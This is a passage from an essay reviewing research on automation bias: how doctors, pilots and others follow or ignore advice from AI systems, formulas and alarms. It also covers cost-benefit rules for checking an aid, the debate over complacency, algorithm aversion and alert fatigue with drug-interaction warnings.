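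Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information from people has the same effect. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a senior consultant will presumably also do worse than one who hears the right diagnosis. If so, the trial by Qazi and colleagues may show only that wrong information misleads people, which was already known. Qazi and colleagues can't rule this out, because no physician in the trial received the same advice under a colleague's name.

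The objection is strong against the label "automation bias" but weaker against the practical finding that training in critical evaluation and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT did not prevent the errors. A hospital that installs such a system also gives doctors advice in cases where they might otherwise have consulted nobody, so the system's mistakes matter even if they are no more persuasive than a colleague's.

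In another paper, Rodman and Zwaan suggested evaluating whether a clinician and a model together perform better than a clinician alone, according to the HealthManagement summary *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*. This standard applies the no-aid test to the whole mixture of right and wrong advice, and it would require an arm of clinicians working without the model, which this trial lacked.

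### The same advice under a human label

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run a fairly good version of the colleague test with doctors. In *Do as AI say*, they gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

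Radiologists were 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 38% more accurate. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. Some physicians were far more easily misled than others. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians were never misled.

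This result supports Zwaan and her co-authors, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there is no difference. For the internal and emergency physicians in particular, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect of the label. The experiment also had no unaided arm, so it can't show how much of the 40% was harm and how much was benefit.

Two years later the same group ran a version with 222 physicians and only correct advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that accuracy was higher overall when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, although the difference was not significant for radiologists or for the other physicians separately. The radiologists no longer rated AI advice as poorer, and they were more confident in their diagnoses when they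 thought an AI had helped. Attitudes may have changed, but following correct advice more closely is not evidence of bias, and this experiment could not test whether physicians would also follow incorrect advice.

Whether advice was labelled as AI or human also mattered little in an experiment on target identification. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. After each first answer, the cadets usually saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries on how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it.

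The cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the analyst, compared with 12.1% and 11.1% in the comparison group. The difference between AI and analyst was not significant in either group. How well prepared the adviser was mattered more to the cadets, who switched 8.5% of the time when it had undergone extensive testing and training and 4.6% when testing was still under way. Overall switching is about twice as high in the paper's summary statistics, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the others, so the comparisons between adviser labels are more reliable than the absolute rates.

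Those percentages mix right and wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues report errors only for advice labeled as coming from an AI, so their results don't show whether wrong advice from an analyst would have misled people as often. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% in the comparison group. When the researchers analyzed only the trials with wrong AI advice, they used a statistical model to estimate the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%.

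They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, which would be severe under-reliance. But that figure probably includes cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change. There were 229 "rejections" in 516 trials, and the advice was right in only about half of the 516. If all 229 were rejections of correct advice, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. A beneficial switch rate would avoid the problem because it counts only cases where the first answer was wrong.

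Labelling a source as human or machine seems to affect people's opinions more than their actions. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge faulty arguments, participants trusted comments more, and rated them higher overall, when they were labelled as human-written rather than AI-written. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. Neither finding suggests that people see machines as beyond question. In the experiments that recorded decisions, the machine label by itself had little or no detectable effect on whether professionals followed the advice.

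### Anchoring, confirmation bias and deference

If the source of a suggestion matters little, some of what researchers call automation bias may be anchoring, the pull of a first value or suggestion on later judgement. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number draws people's estimates towards it. When people see a suggestion should then matter more than whether it is labelled as coming from a machine. There is some evidence that timing matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement.

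Emely Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring in the same people for *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same people estimated again with an AI's figure on the screen. The exact percentage matters less to a patient than whether it reaches 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. The researchers therefore counted automation bias when someone moved from the correct side of 25% to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. For anchoring, they began from a standard measure of how far people move towards advice:

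weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose the true figure is 30%, a pathologist first estimates 32%, the AI gives 16% and she settles on 24%. The weight is 0.5, and she has made a harmful switch because 24% is below the threshold. If the AI had given 20% and she had settled on 26%, the weight would still be 0.5, but her classification would be right. Anchoring is a matter of degree and can pull people towards good advice as well as bad, whereas a harmful switch happens only when wrong advice moves a judgement across the threshold.

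At the 25% threshold, the 560 readings with AI help included slightly more harmful switches (38, or about 7%) than beneficial ones (29), although the average error of the professionals' estimates fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. The harmful switch rate defined earlier would be higher than 7%, because the 7% is a share of all readings.

In their final estimates, people gave an average weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the person's, and 0.30 when it was further away. A ten-second limit raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the limit, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the limit and 19 without it.

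A weight of 0.44 isn't necessarily a bias, because it is sensible to average the estimates of two advisers who are independent and about equally good. Seeing the AI's figure may also not account for all of the 0.44. Nobody in the study repeated the task unaided, and both a person's second estimate and the AI's estimate track the true percentage, so the calculation would probably give the AI some weight even if its figure had been hidden. Similarly, some of the 38 harmful switches may be ordinary wavering by people whose estimates were near 25%. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that the AI influenced people more than any other second opinion would have.

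Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits an existing belief, can make a doctor more or less likely to accept a machine's advice, depending on whether she sees the advice before forming her own judgement. If the advice comes first, she looks for features that fit it. Gaube and colleagues suggest this, together with anchoring, as a possible explanation for their 2021 results. If she judges first, she clings to her own answer, which helps if she is right and the advice is wrong, but harms her accuracy if the reverse is true. The pathology professionals had already judged each image, and they were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their judgement, whether or not the suggestions were correct.

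Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically ask a colleague for advice after their own first look at a case, and that the two can then discuss it. Software can display its answer before the doctor has looked at all, and many programs cannot discuss that answer. Experiments on deference that label the same text as written by a person or by a machine deliberately remove these differences, to isolate the effect of believing that a machine wrote it. That belief may be one of the less important differences between consulting a colleague and consulting a machine.

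### A laboratory value, a copied diagnosis and a calculator

Both tests have trouble with some everyday errors. Suppose a hospital analyser reports a dangerously high potassium level because blood cells broke open in the tube and released their potassium, and a doctor treats a patient who doesn't need it. She wouldn't have done so without the number, so the output caused her error. But the no-aid test alone would count every error caused by a false reading, even one from a faulty thermometer, as automation bias. A colleague who read out the same number over the telephone would have misled her just as much.

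Jovchevski and colleagues' condition about contrary evidence is more useful here. It is fair to call this automation bias if the laboratory had attached a warning about the sample and she treated the patient without reading it, but not if nothing suggested that the sample was damaged.

It seems better to reserve "automation bias" for cases in which the software itself selects or generates the diagnosis, and to describe uncritical reliance on a copied diagnosis as misplaced trust in a record. Suppose one doctor writes "migraine" after a hurried visit, three more copy the note forward, and a fifth treats the patient for migraine without taking a new history. The fifth doctor deferred to a colleague, and perhaps anchored on the colleague's word. The record software didn't assess the diagnosis, but it made things worse by making one old opinion look like four recent ones.

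Automation bias can occur even when the machine works correctly. For example, a nurse calculating a dose might type 50 instead of 5.0 into a calculator and get an answer ten times too large. The typing error is an ordinary slip. If she then gives the dose, though she would have noticed the absurd figure had she done the sum on paper, she has let the output replace her own check, which fits the definition of automation bias.

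Someone using a calculator doesn't need to redo every sum by hand, because its arithmetic is reliable. She needs to check only what she typed and whether the answer is plausible. A language model needs more checking, because it can give a wrong answer to a correctly typed question. According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Rodman and Zwaan similarly describe such models as closer to "cognitive partners" than to fixed calculators.

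### What may set machines apart

A machine's errors differ most clearly from a colleague's in how many people they reach. A consultant with a mistaken idea about jaw pain misleads the people who ask her, while a flaw in widely used software reaches every clinic that runs it. Shared software also weakens second opinions. If two doctors each independently miss 10% of cases, both miss the same case only 1% of the time. If half of each doctor's misses instead come from the same flaw in software they share, each still misses 10%, but both miss the same case a little over 5% of the time.

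This follows from arithmetic and from how software is distributed, and it would hold even if people trusted machines no more than colleagues. Some evidence also suggests that differences between people are too small to cancel out the error. In the mammography experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy among radiologists at every level of experience. The label experiments can't measure the danger, because they test one reader at a time. A printed guideline containing an error would have the same effect, so the difference is one of scale and uniformity.

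There is only weak evidence for another suggestion, that people follow machines because machines seem neutral, with no career to protect and no bad days. In Kahn and colleagues' comparison group, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets slightly more disagreed than agreed. Yet the comparison group didn't follow the AI significantly more than the human analyst. None of these experiments separately tested belief in machines' impartiality, which is different from belief in their accuracy.

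There is better evidence that people follow advice more readily when it shows no doubt. *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*, an article from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes an experiment in which radiologists moved towards an AI's prediction only when it showed no uncertainty. The cadets' greater willingness to follow a well-tested adviser is consistent with this. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues found that physicians who relied on wrong advice often felt less confident about it, so a display that showed uncertainty might have strengthened a doubt they already had. But a colleague can also sound certain, and a program can show its uncertainty as a percentage, so this evidence is more about how advice is presented than whether it comes from a machine.

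## When trusting a machine is reasonable

Relying on an aid can be reasonable even when the aid causes an error. Professionals also rely on thermometers, reference books and colleagues, all of which are sometimes wrong, and they would not have time to do their work if they checked everything.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

chance that the aid is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided by finding it > cost of the check.

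*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a version of this rule in which catching an error avoids only part of the loss it would cause, because the person who finds it still has to redo the task and may get it wrong.

Suppose a program calculates doses, and checking each dose takes £3 worth of a doctor's time. The table applies the rule to four invented kinds of failure.

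| Failure | Chance of error | Chance a check finds it | Loss avoided | Expected saving per check | Worth £3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 in 50 | 90% | £500 | £9.00 | Yes |
| Rare | 1 in 5,000 | 90% | £500 | £0.09 | No |
| Rare and severe | 1 in 5,000 | 90% | £100,000 | £18.00 | Yes |
| Common but hard to spot | 1 in 50 | 10% | £500 | £1.00 | No |

Checking 5,000 doses for the rare failure would cost the doctor £15,000 and prevent an average loss of £450, so she does better not to check. Sooner or later she will give a wrong dose that a check would have caught, and anyone investigating that case will find that she accepted a computer's figure without looking at it. Her policy was still sound, and she should keep it unless the error shows that the program fails more often than she thought. At the same failure rate, checking becomes worthwhile only when the loss from a wrong dose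 exceeds about £16,700.

In the last row of the table, the failure is common, but the doctor is so unlikely to spot it that looking for it is a waste of her time. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position with errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. Under the rule for when to check, such people shouldn't bother, which is a reason for somebody else to check or for not using the aid at all.

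The rule is also hard to apply because it depends on the chance of error in the case at hand. A program that is wrong once in 5,000 doses overall may be wrong once in 20 for patients with failing kidneys. And a doctor who never checks cannot notice when a software update has made a rare failure common. An occasional check is therefore more useful than the rule implies, because it also tests whether her estimate of the failure rate is still right.

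### When one person checks and another bears the loss

The doctor who skips a check saves her own time, while the patient suffers most of the harm if the dose is wrong. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show what a person's own costs do to her choices. In their model, a rational person accepts an AI's answer instead of working out her own when

AI's accuracy ≥ her accuracy − effort ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong).

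Suppose a professional would be right 90% of the time on her own, avoiding the effort is worth 1 unit to her, and the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10 units. She will then accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. Even if she knows she would do better herself, the improvement isn't worth the effort to her.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether changing the rewards would change behaviour. They had 180 people name the objects in 30 distorted pictures, with an AI's advice available. One group earned £0.06 for every right answer. A second earned £0.03, plus another £0.03 if they had worked the answer out themselves. A third earned £0.03, plus £0.06 for working the answer out themselves, but only when the AI had low confidence. The third scheme reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, while the second encouraged people to pursue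 the bonus at the expense of accuracy.

Paying people to work independently will make them do more of it, so the experiment doesn't prove that effort caused the over-reliance in the first group. It does suggest that much of the deference was a choice people could change when they were paid to. Beck and colleagues' bonus made no difference, but it rewarded accuracy rather than independent work.

Whether the person in this model over-relies depends on whose costs count. By her own lights she is relying correctly, but her employer may disagree. Huang and colleagues work through this conflict with illustrative figures in which the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. A success is worth 8 units to the worker and a failure costs her 6. For the institution the figures are 14 and 12, and it bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. If doing the task by hand costs her 2.5 units and using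 the AI costs nothing, their formulas give these results:

| Way of working | Success rate | Value to worker | Value to institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, with a skilled check | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors gains too little from looking for them, so she accepts its output unchecked. This leaves her better off than when she worked by hand but leaves the institution worse off, whereas a skilled checker using the same AI makes both better off. Small differences in checking skill can produce large differences in behavior, because a worker does best by handing over either all of a task or none of it. A more accurate AI can also make some workers less valuable, because it leads them to hand over work that they should have done or checked.

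Real workers also care about their patients and their reputations, which narrows the gap between the two columns of values. But in the model, workers who have misjudged nothing can still produce all the symptoms of automation bias in an organisation. Warning them about the machine's errors would not help, because they already know about them.

### Combining two judgements

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that in many settings, people using decision aids effectively cannot verify the output independently when they have to decide. The paper contrasts this with chatbots, whose users can look a fact up elsewhere or ask for a new answer, though the same chatbot may repeat its mistake. A doctor who cannot check an aid can still weigh its answer against her own.

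Suppose an aid has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. It indicates disease in a patient. The doctor, whose own sensitivity and specificity are 80%, has examined him and thinks he is healthy. How far each opinion should move the odds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that opinion occurs with sick patients than with healthy ones. The aid indicates disease in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, a ratio of 9. The doctor judges 20% of the sick and 80% of the healthy to be free of disease, a ratio of 0.25. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

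odds of disease afterwards = odds beforehand × 9 × 0.25 = odds beforehand × 2.25.

In a clinic where half of such patients have the disease, the odds go from 1 to 2.25, which is a 69% chance. The doctor should give up her own opinion, although she will abandon a correct answer in 31% of these disagreements. Each of those would count as a harmful switch in an experiment. Where only 10% of patients have the disease, the odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, which is a 20% chance. There she should still think the patient is probably healthy, though a 20% chance may justify another test.

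This calculation fails if the doctor and the aid tend to be wrong about the same patients. For instance, both might rely mainly on chest pain and so miss heart disease that appears as an aching jaw. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of patients (10% of 20%). The table compares this with a case in which each is as accurate as before, but both are wrong on 6% of sick patients and 6% of healthy ones.

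| Opinions | Base rate | Chance of disease, independent errors | Chance of disease, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid: disease. Doctor: no disease | 50% | 69% | 78% |
| Aid: disease. Doctor: no disease | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Both: disease | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Both: disease | 10% | 80% | 58% |

When a doctor and an aid share errors, their agreement is less convincing. With a base rate of 10%, the chance of disease when both indicate it falls from 80% to 58%. But shared errors also strengthen the case for trusting the aid when the two disagree. The doctor now makes many of the same mistakes as the aid, so the aid is less likely to be wrong when she contradicts it. If she is wrong every time the aid is wrong, the aid is right whenever they disagree.

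All of this assumes the doctor made up her mind before she saw the aid's answer. If she saw it first, she may only be repeating it, and counting her agreement as a second opinion would use the same evidence twice. The accuracy figures are also averages. A doctor who has learned that the pain comes on when the man climbs stairs has information the software lacks, so her opinion of this patient deserves more weight than her 80% average suggests.

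### How much monitoring is enough

People who supervise a machine have to choose where to look. A pilot who glances at a gauge every five seconds will sometimes miss a fault, even if that is the best she can manage while flying the aircraft. Moray and Inagaki therefore argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed signal cannot prove complacency. To prove it, an observer has to specify the optimal rate of monitoring and show that the person fell below it. They also object, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling an operator complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor system design.

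Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, calculated the optimal rate for looking at each task in the flight simulation that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had used in 1993. People in the simulation steer, manage fuel and have ten seconds to fix any engine fault that the software doesn't fix. In a pilot study, volunteers looked at one task at a time in time with a metronome, so that the researchers could measure how performance fell when people looked less often. The researchers then calculated that someone making one glance per second should look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 and the fuel display every 8.5.

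Catching a given share of the software's failures took almost the same amount of checking whether it corrected 87.5% of faults or 56.25%, because the failures came at random.

Bagheri and Jamieson compared this optimum with the eye movements of 24 people over two hours. Those whose software was steadily reliable looked at the gauges least often and caught the fewest failures, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient, and by the eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks it was comparable to that of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which should grow as people get used to a reliable system. Researchers who counted only missed failures would not have seen the improvement, because detection scores stayed low. The group with steadily poor software did better than the group with steadily good software, which also counts against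 the idea that steady performance alone makes people stop looking.

But their optimum depends on a debatable choice. The model measures the percentage of failures missed, so missing both failures in a block with good software counts the same as missing all seven in a block with poor software. Under the checking rule, these cases would count differently, because checking is less useful when there are fewer failures to find. If every missed failure counted equally, the optimal rate of checking would fall as the software improved, and the people who checked good software less often might have been closer to the right rate than they seemed.

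Choosing a benchmark for how often people should check a machine is even harder outside a simulator. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an aviation safety reference, says it is very difficult to rigorously define an optimal rate of checking for people who supervise automated systems. Nobody has a formula for how often a doctor with many other things to look at should reopen a chart that software has already screened. It is still possible to show that someone checks too little when a check takes little effort, is reliable and the stakes are high, because any plausible optimum would include that check.

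### The dispute over "folk models"

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object to circular explanations of error, with complacency as their main example. An investigator might say that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, when her only evidence of complacency is that he missed the warning. Dekker and Hollnagel call such terms "folk models" because they replace one broad label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure. They argue that no observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and that people soon apply it to situations it was never meant for. They propose that researchers pay less attention to states of mind they can only infer, and more to what people do.

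Current definitions of complacency give them some support. SKYbrary lists writers who have equated the term with overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and even loss of situational awareness. An investigator could not tell from any of these descriptions what to look for in someone's conduct.

Calling people complacent can add little to an explanation of what they did, as an incident on the British railways shows. In May 2015, a team working near Doncaster walked back along the track while trains were running, without incident. They did so again after lunch and had a near miss. According to Aerossurance, the whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. But the useful explanation is that they expected to be safe because they had just done the same thing safely. An investigator could test that explanation, for example by checking whether teams take the precaution less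 often after a walk without trouble, but calling the team complacent adds nothing further to test.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that the field's main concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around her) rest on a large body of experiments. They argue that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, that the concepts are distinct from performance, and that evidence could count against them. This is a good answer for trust, which a researcher can measure before a task and then compare with what a person does. But they don't defend complacency, and their argument doesn't automatically extend to it, so explaining the missed warning by complacency is still circular.

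"Automation bias" can be a circular explanation if it is used as the cause of the errors it names. Not all of the research avoids this. The studies that avoid it best recorded what people looked at separately from whether they erred. Manzey and colleagues, for example, could have found that everyone who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings, which would have ruled out failure to check as the explanation. Bagheri and Jamieson's eye tracking meets the same standard, and they did find evidence against the explanation they were testing.

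Skitka's experiment with students supports a narrower conclusion. Its unaided group shows that the aid caused the missed events, and "automation bias" is a fair name for that effect as long as the term isn't also used to explain it. The term can be applied in the same way to counts of harmful switches, where people abandon a right answer for a wrong one, if a comparison group rules out changes they would have made without the aid. Counting these switches requires no theory about anyone's state of mind.

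The 1993 experiment is more open to challenge. It showed that steady automation and competing tasks together led people to miss failures, but the researchers inferred complacency from those misses without measuring where people looked. Accident reports that mention complacency or over-trust are weaker evidence still, because the investigator usually has one event, no comparison group and knowledge of the outcome.

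### Formulas against unaided judgement

Research on over-trust usually examines cases where the machine is wrong. Older studies compared how often people and machines are right, and generally found that machines are right more often. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between clinicians' predictions and those of simple statistical formulas, about matters such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well as the clinicians or better in nearly all of them.

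In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those made by formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. The formulas were still more accurate on average when the clinicians were more experienced.

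A formula's main advantage is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts. It also weights each fact by how well that fact predicted past outcomes. If a formula is right more often than the professional who uses it, overriding it will usually make decisions worse, unless she knows something the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a particular evening, and someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

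People find too many reasons to make exceptions to a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, reported that when clinicians could override a formula, they spoiled correct predictions more often than they fixed wrong ones. A hospital that worries only about doctors accepting wrong advice may therefore encourage the more harmful error of rejecting correct advice. Skitka's aided students had the higher total score despite their errors, and would have done worse if they had ignored the aid altogether.

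This evidence is a limited defence of trusting computers in general. The studies compared formulas alone with people alone, and each formula had been tested against known outcomes. The evidence supports deferring to an aid with that kind of record on similar cases. It gives no particular reason to defer to an alert whose accuracy no hospital has measured, or to a formula developed on patients quite unlike those being assessed.

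### Aversion and appreciation

People often resist formulas that outperform them, which suggests that they don't follow machines too readily as a general rule. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. MIT's *How we really judge AI* summarizes the finding by saying that people are less forgiving of a machine's errors than of a person's.

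Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people making numerical estimates and forecasts gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. But experienced professionals who made forecasts as part of their work relied on the algorithm too little. They gave its advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

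The two results are compatible, since the people who turned against the algorithm had watched it fail and those who favoured it generally had not. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, offers a broader explanation. According to MIT Sloan, it covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. It concludes that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a person and don't think the task requires attention to someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise they tend to prefer a human. That would predict resistance to software in medicine, where both patients and doctors tend to regard each case as individual.

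On average, people are slightly averse to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper also argues that the aversion varies greatly with context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* found that people who had to act on advice strongly preferred it to come from a human, but that this preference faded among people who were only judging the advice from outside.

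These aversion studies are weaker evidence about over-reliance than they seem, because most of them measured which source people preferred, and many of the participants were consumers. Someone may prefer a human adviser and still accept whatever the software displays because no human adviser is available. The radiologists who rated advice lower when they believed an AI had written it still followed it just as much. Aversion research does rule out the simple claim that people are in awe of computers, but it doesn't show whether people check the output enough.

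### What remains of the bias

Much of what looks like automation bias may be reasonable behavior that turned out badly, or behavior that benefited the worker and harmed someone else. The word "bias" still fits when people's reliance on an aid does not change in response to things that should change it, such as the aid's accuracy or clear evidence that the aid is wrong.

The clearest example is the experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants saw a detector's answer before looking for a camouflaged soldier. According to the combination formula, a detector that is right 90% of the time should get far more weight than one that is right 60% of the time. Yet the stated accuracy made no difference to how often participants erred. The effort of checking can't explain this, because taking account of the stated accuracy required no extra looking. One possible explanation is that participants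 didn't believe what the researchers told them.

Skitka's students seem to have gained nothing by neglecting gauges they knew to be accurate, which is evidence of over-reliance. Looking at a gauge took attention away from steering, so neglecting the gauges might have been reasonable if it had improved their steering, but students with the aid steered no better than those without it.

The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning went against a rule they endorsed on the questionnaire. They may have had reasons under pressure that the questionnaire didn't capture. But the time and effort of checking don't explain the shutdown well, because the pilots had other indicators in front of them and could have lost a working engine if they were wrong.

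Some of Manzey and colleagues' participants are even harder to excuse, because they accepted a wrong diagnosis after opening every reading needed to reject it. Deferring to an aid after checking it can be right if the aid is more reliable than the evidence against it, but here the readings were enough to show that the diagnosis was wrong.

People can also trust machines too little. The students who searched blurred digits for a 3 ignored "no threat" cues that were right 90% of the time, and clinicians override formulas that predict better than they do. The same person can accept a poor program's answer because it appeared first and reject a good program's answer because she saw it fail once. Telling her to trust machines less would help with the poor program but hurt with the good one.

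## How professionals came to ignore warnings before AI

People who work with warnings every day often come to ignore them after many prove false or unimportant. Hospital staff call this alert fatigue. Although it means giving a machine too little weight, it can occur alongside automation bias. In two well-documented medical accidents, one involving a radiation machine in the 1980s and one an antibiotic in 2013, staff dismissed a computer's warnings while trusting the rest of its output.

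People come to ignore warnings for statistical and social reasons. Even when an alarm is accurate, most of its alerts are false if the problem it detects is rare, so people learn to expect no problem when it sounds. And when a group sees repeated warnings followed by no harm, it may start to see the warning sign as normal.

### Why most alarms for rare problems are false

Suppose a condition affects 1 patient in 1,000, and an alarm for it has 99% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the condition, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 4,995 of the 99,900 who don't have it. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

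99 ÷ (99 + 4,995) = 1.9%,

or about one in 51. Perfect sensitivity would still leave the share below 2%. To make half of the alarms true, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

A nurse is right to conclude that the next alarm is probably false, but a patient who sets off the alarm is still about 19 times as likely to have the condition as a patient picked at random. By the rule for when to check, a £3 check that always finds the problem is worth making if catching a case avoids a loss of more than about £155, and the loss from a dangerous condition is easily larger than that. Experience may not teach her that the check is worthwhile, because more than a third of nurses who had each heard 50 such alarms would never have heard a true one.

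AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, cites a study of intensive care units in which monitors gave 187 warnings per patient per day. In another study, clinicians at primary care clinics for US veterans received more than 100 alerts a day. The guide describes the vast majority of alerts as clinically inconsequential, so clinicians should ignore most of them.

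Ignoring monitor alarms can also kill patients. The same guide cites a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff who failed to respond properly to the alarms. That count doesn't show how many patients the alarms saved, or how many alarms staff were right to ignore. Researchers have studied responses to monitors less than responses to drug alerts, where the software records every click.

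### How often doctors override drug alerts

Prescribing software alerts doctors when they order a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, and they can usually override the alert by giving a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between about half and 96% of alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians then checked patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

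Their judgments depended heavily on the kind of alert. The table shows results from one study in the review, an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
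| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% |

Doctors overrode most allergy alerts and were nearly always right to do so, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. They overrode drug interaction alerts less often, but those overrides were usually wrong.

Other studies give very different figures for overrides of drug interaction alerts. Reviewers judged none of these overrides appropriate in one intensive care study in the review, and 82% appropriate in another. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with one another, so the gap probably comes from differences in the alerts and in each study's criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices whose software already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. It sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The rest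 put patients at risk of harm such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. Five studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for actual harm, and all found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

An appropriate override doesn't prove that the doctor thought about the alert. If 90% of alerts are useless, a doctor who dismisses them all unread will override appropriately 90% of the time.

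A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue either. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a measurable definition of alert fatigue and found only one, based on the number of alerts. They argue that fatigued doctors would dismiss every kind of alert at a similar rate. The doctors in Nanji and colleagues' study didn't, so they may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions. Ray and colleagues would diagnose fatigue only from a sustained fall in appropriate responses below an earlier baseline.

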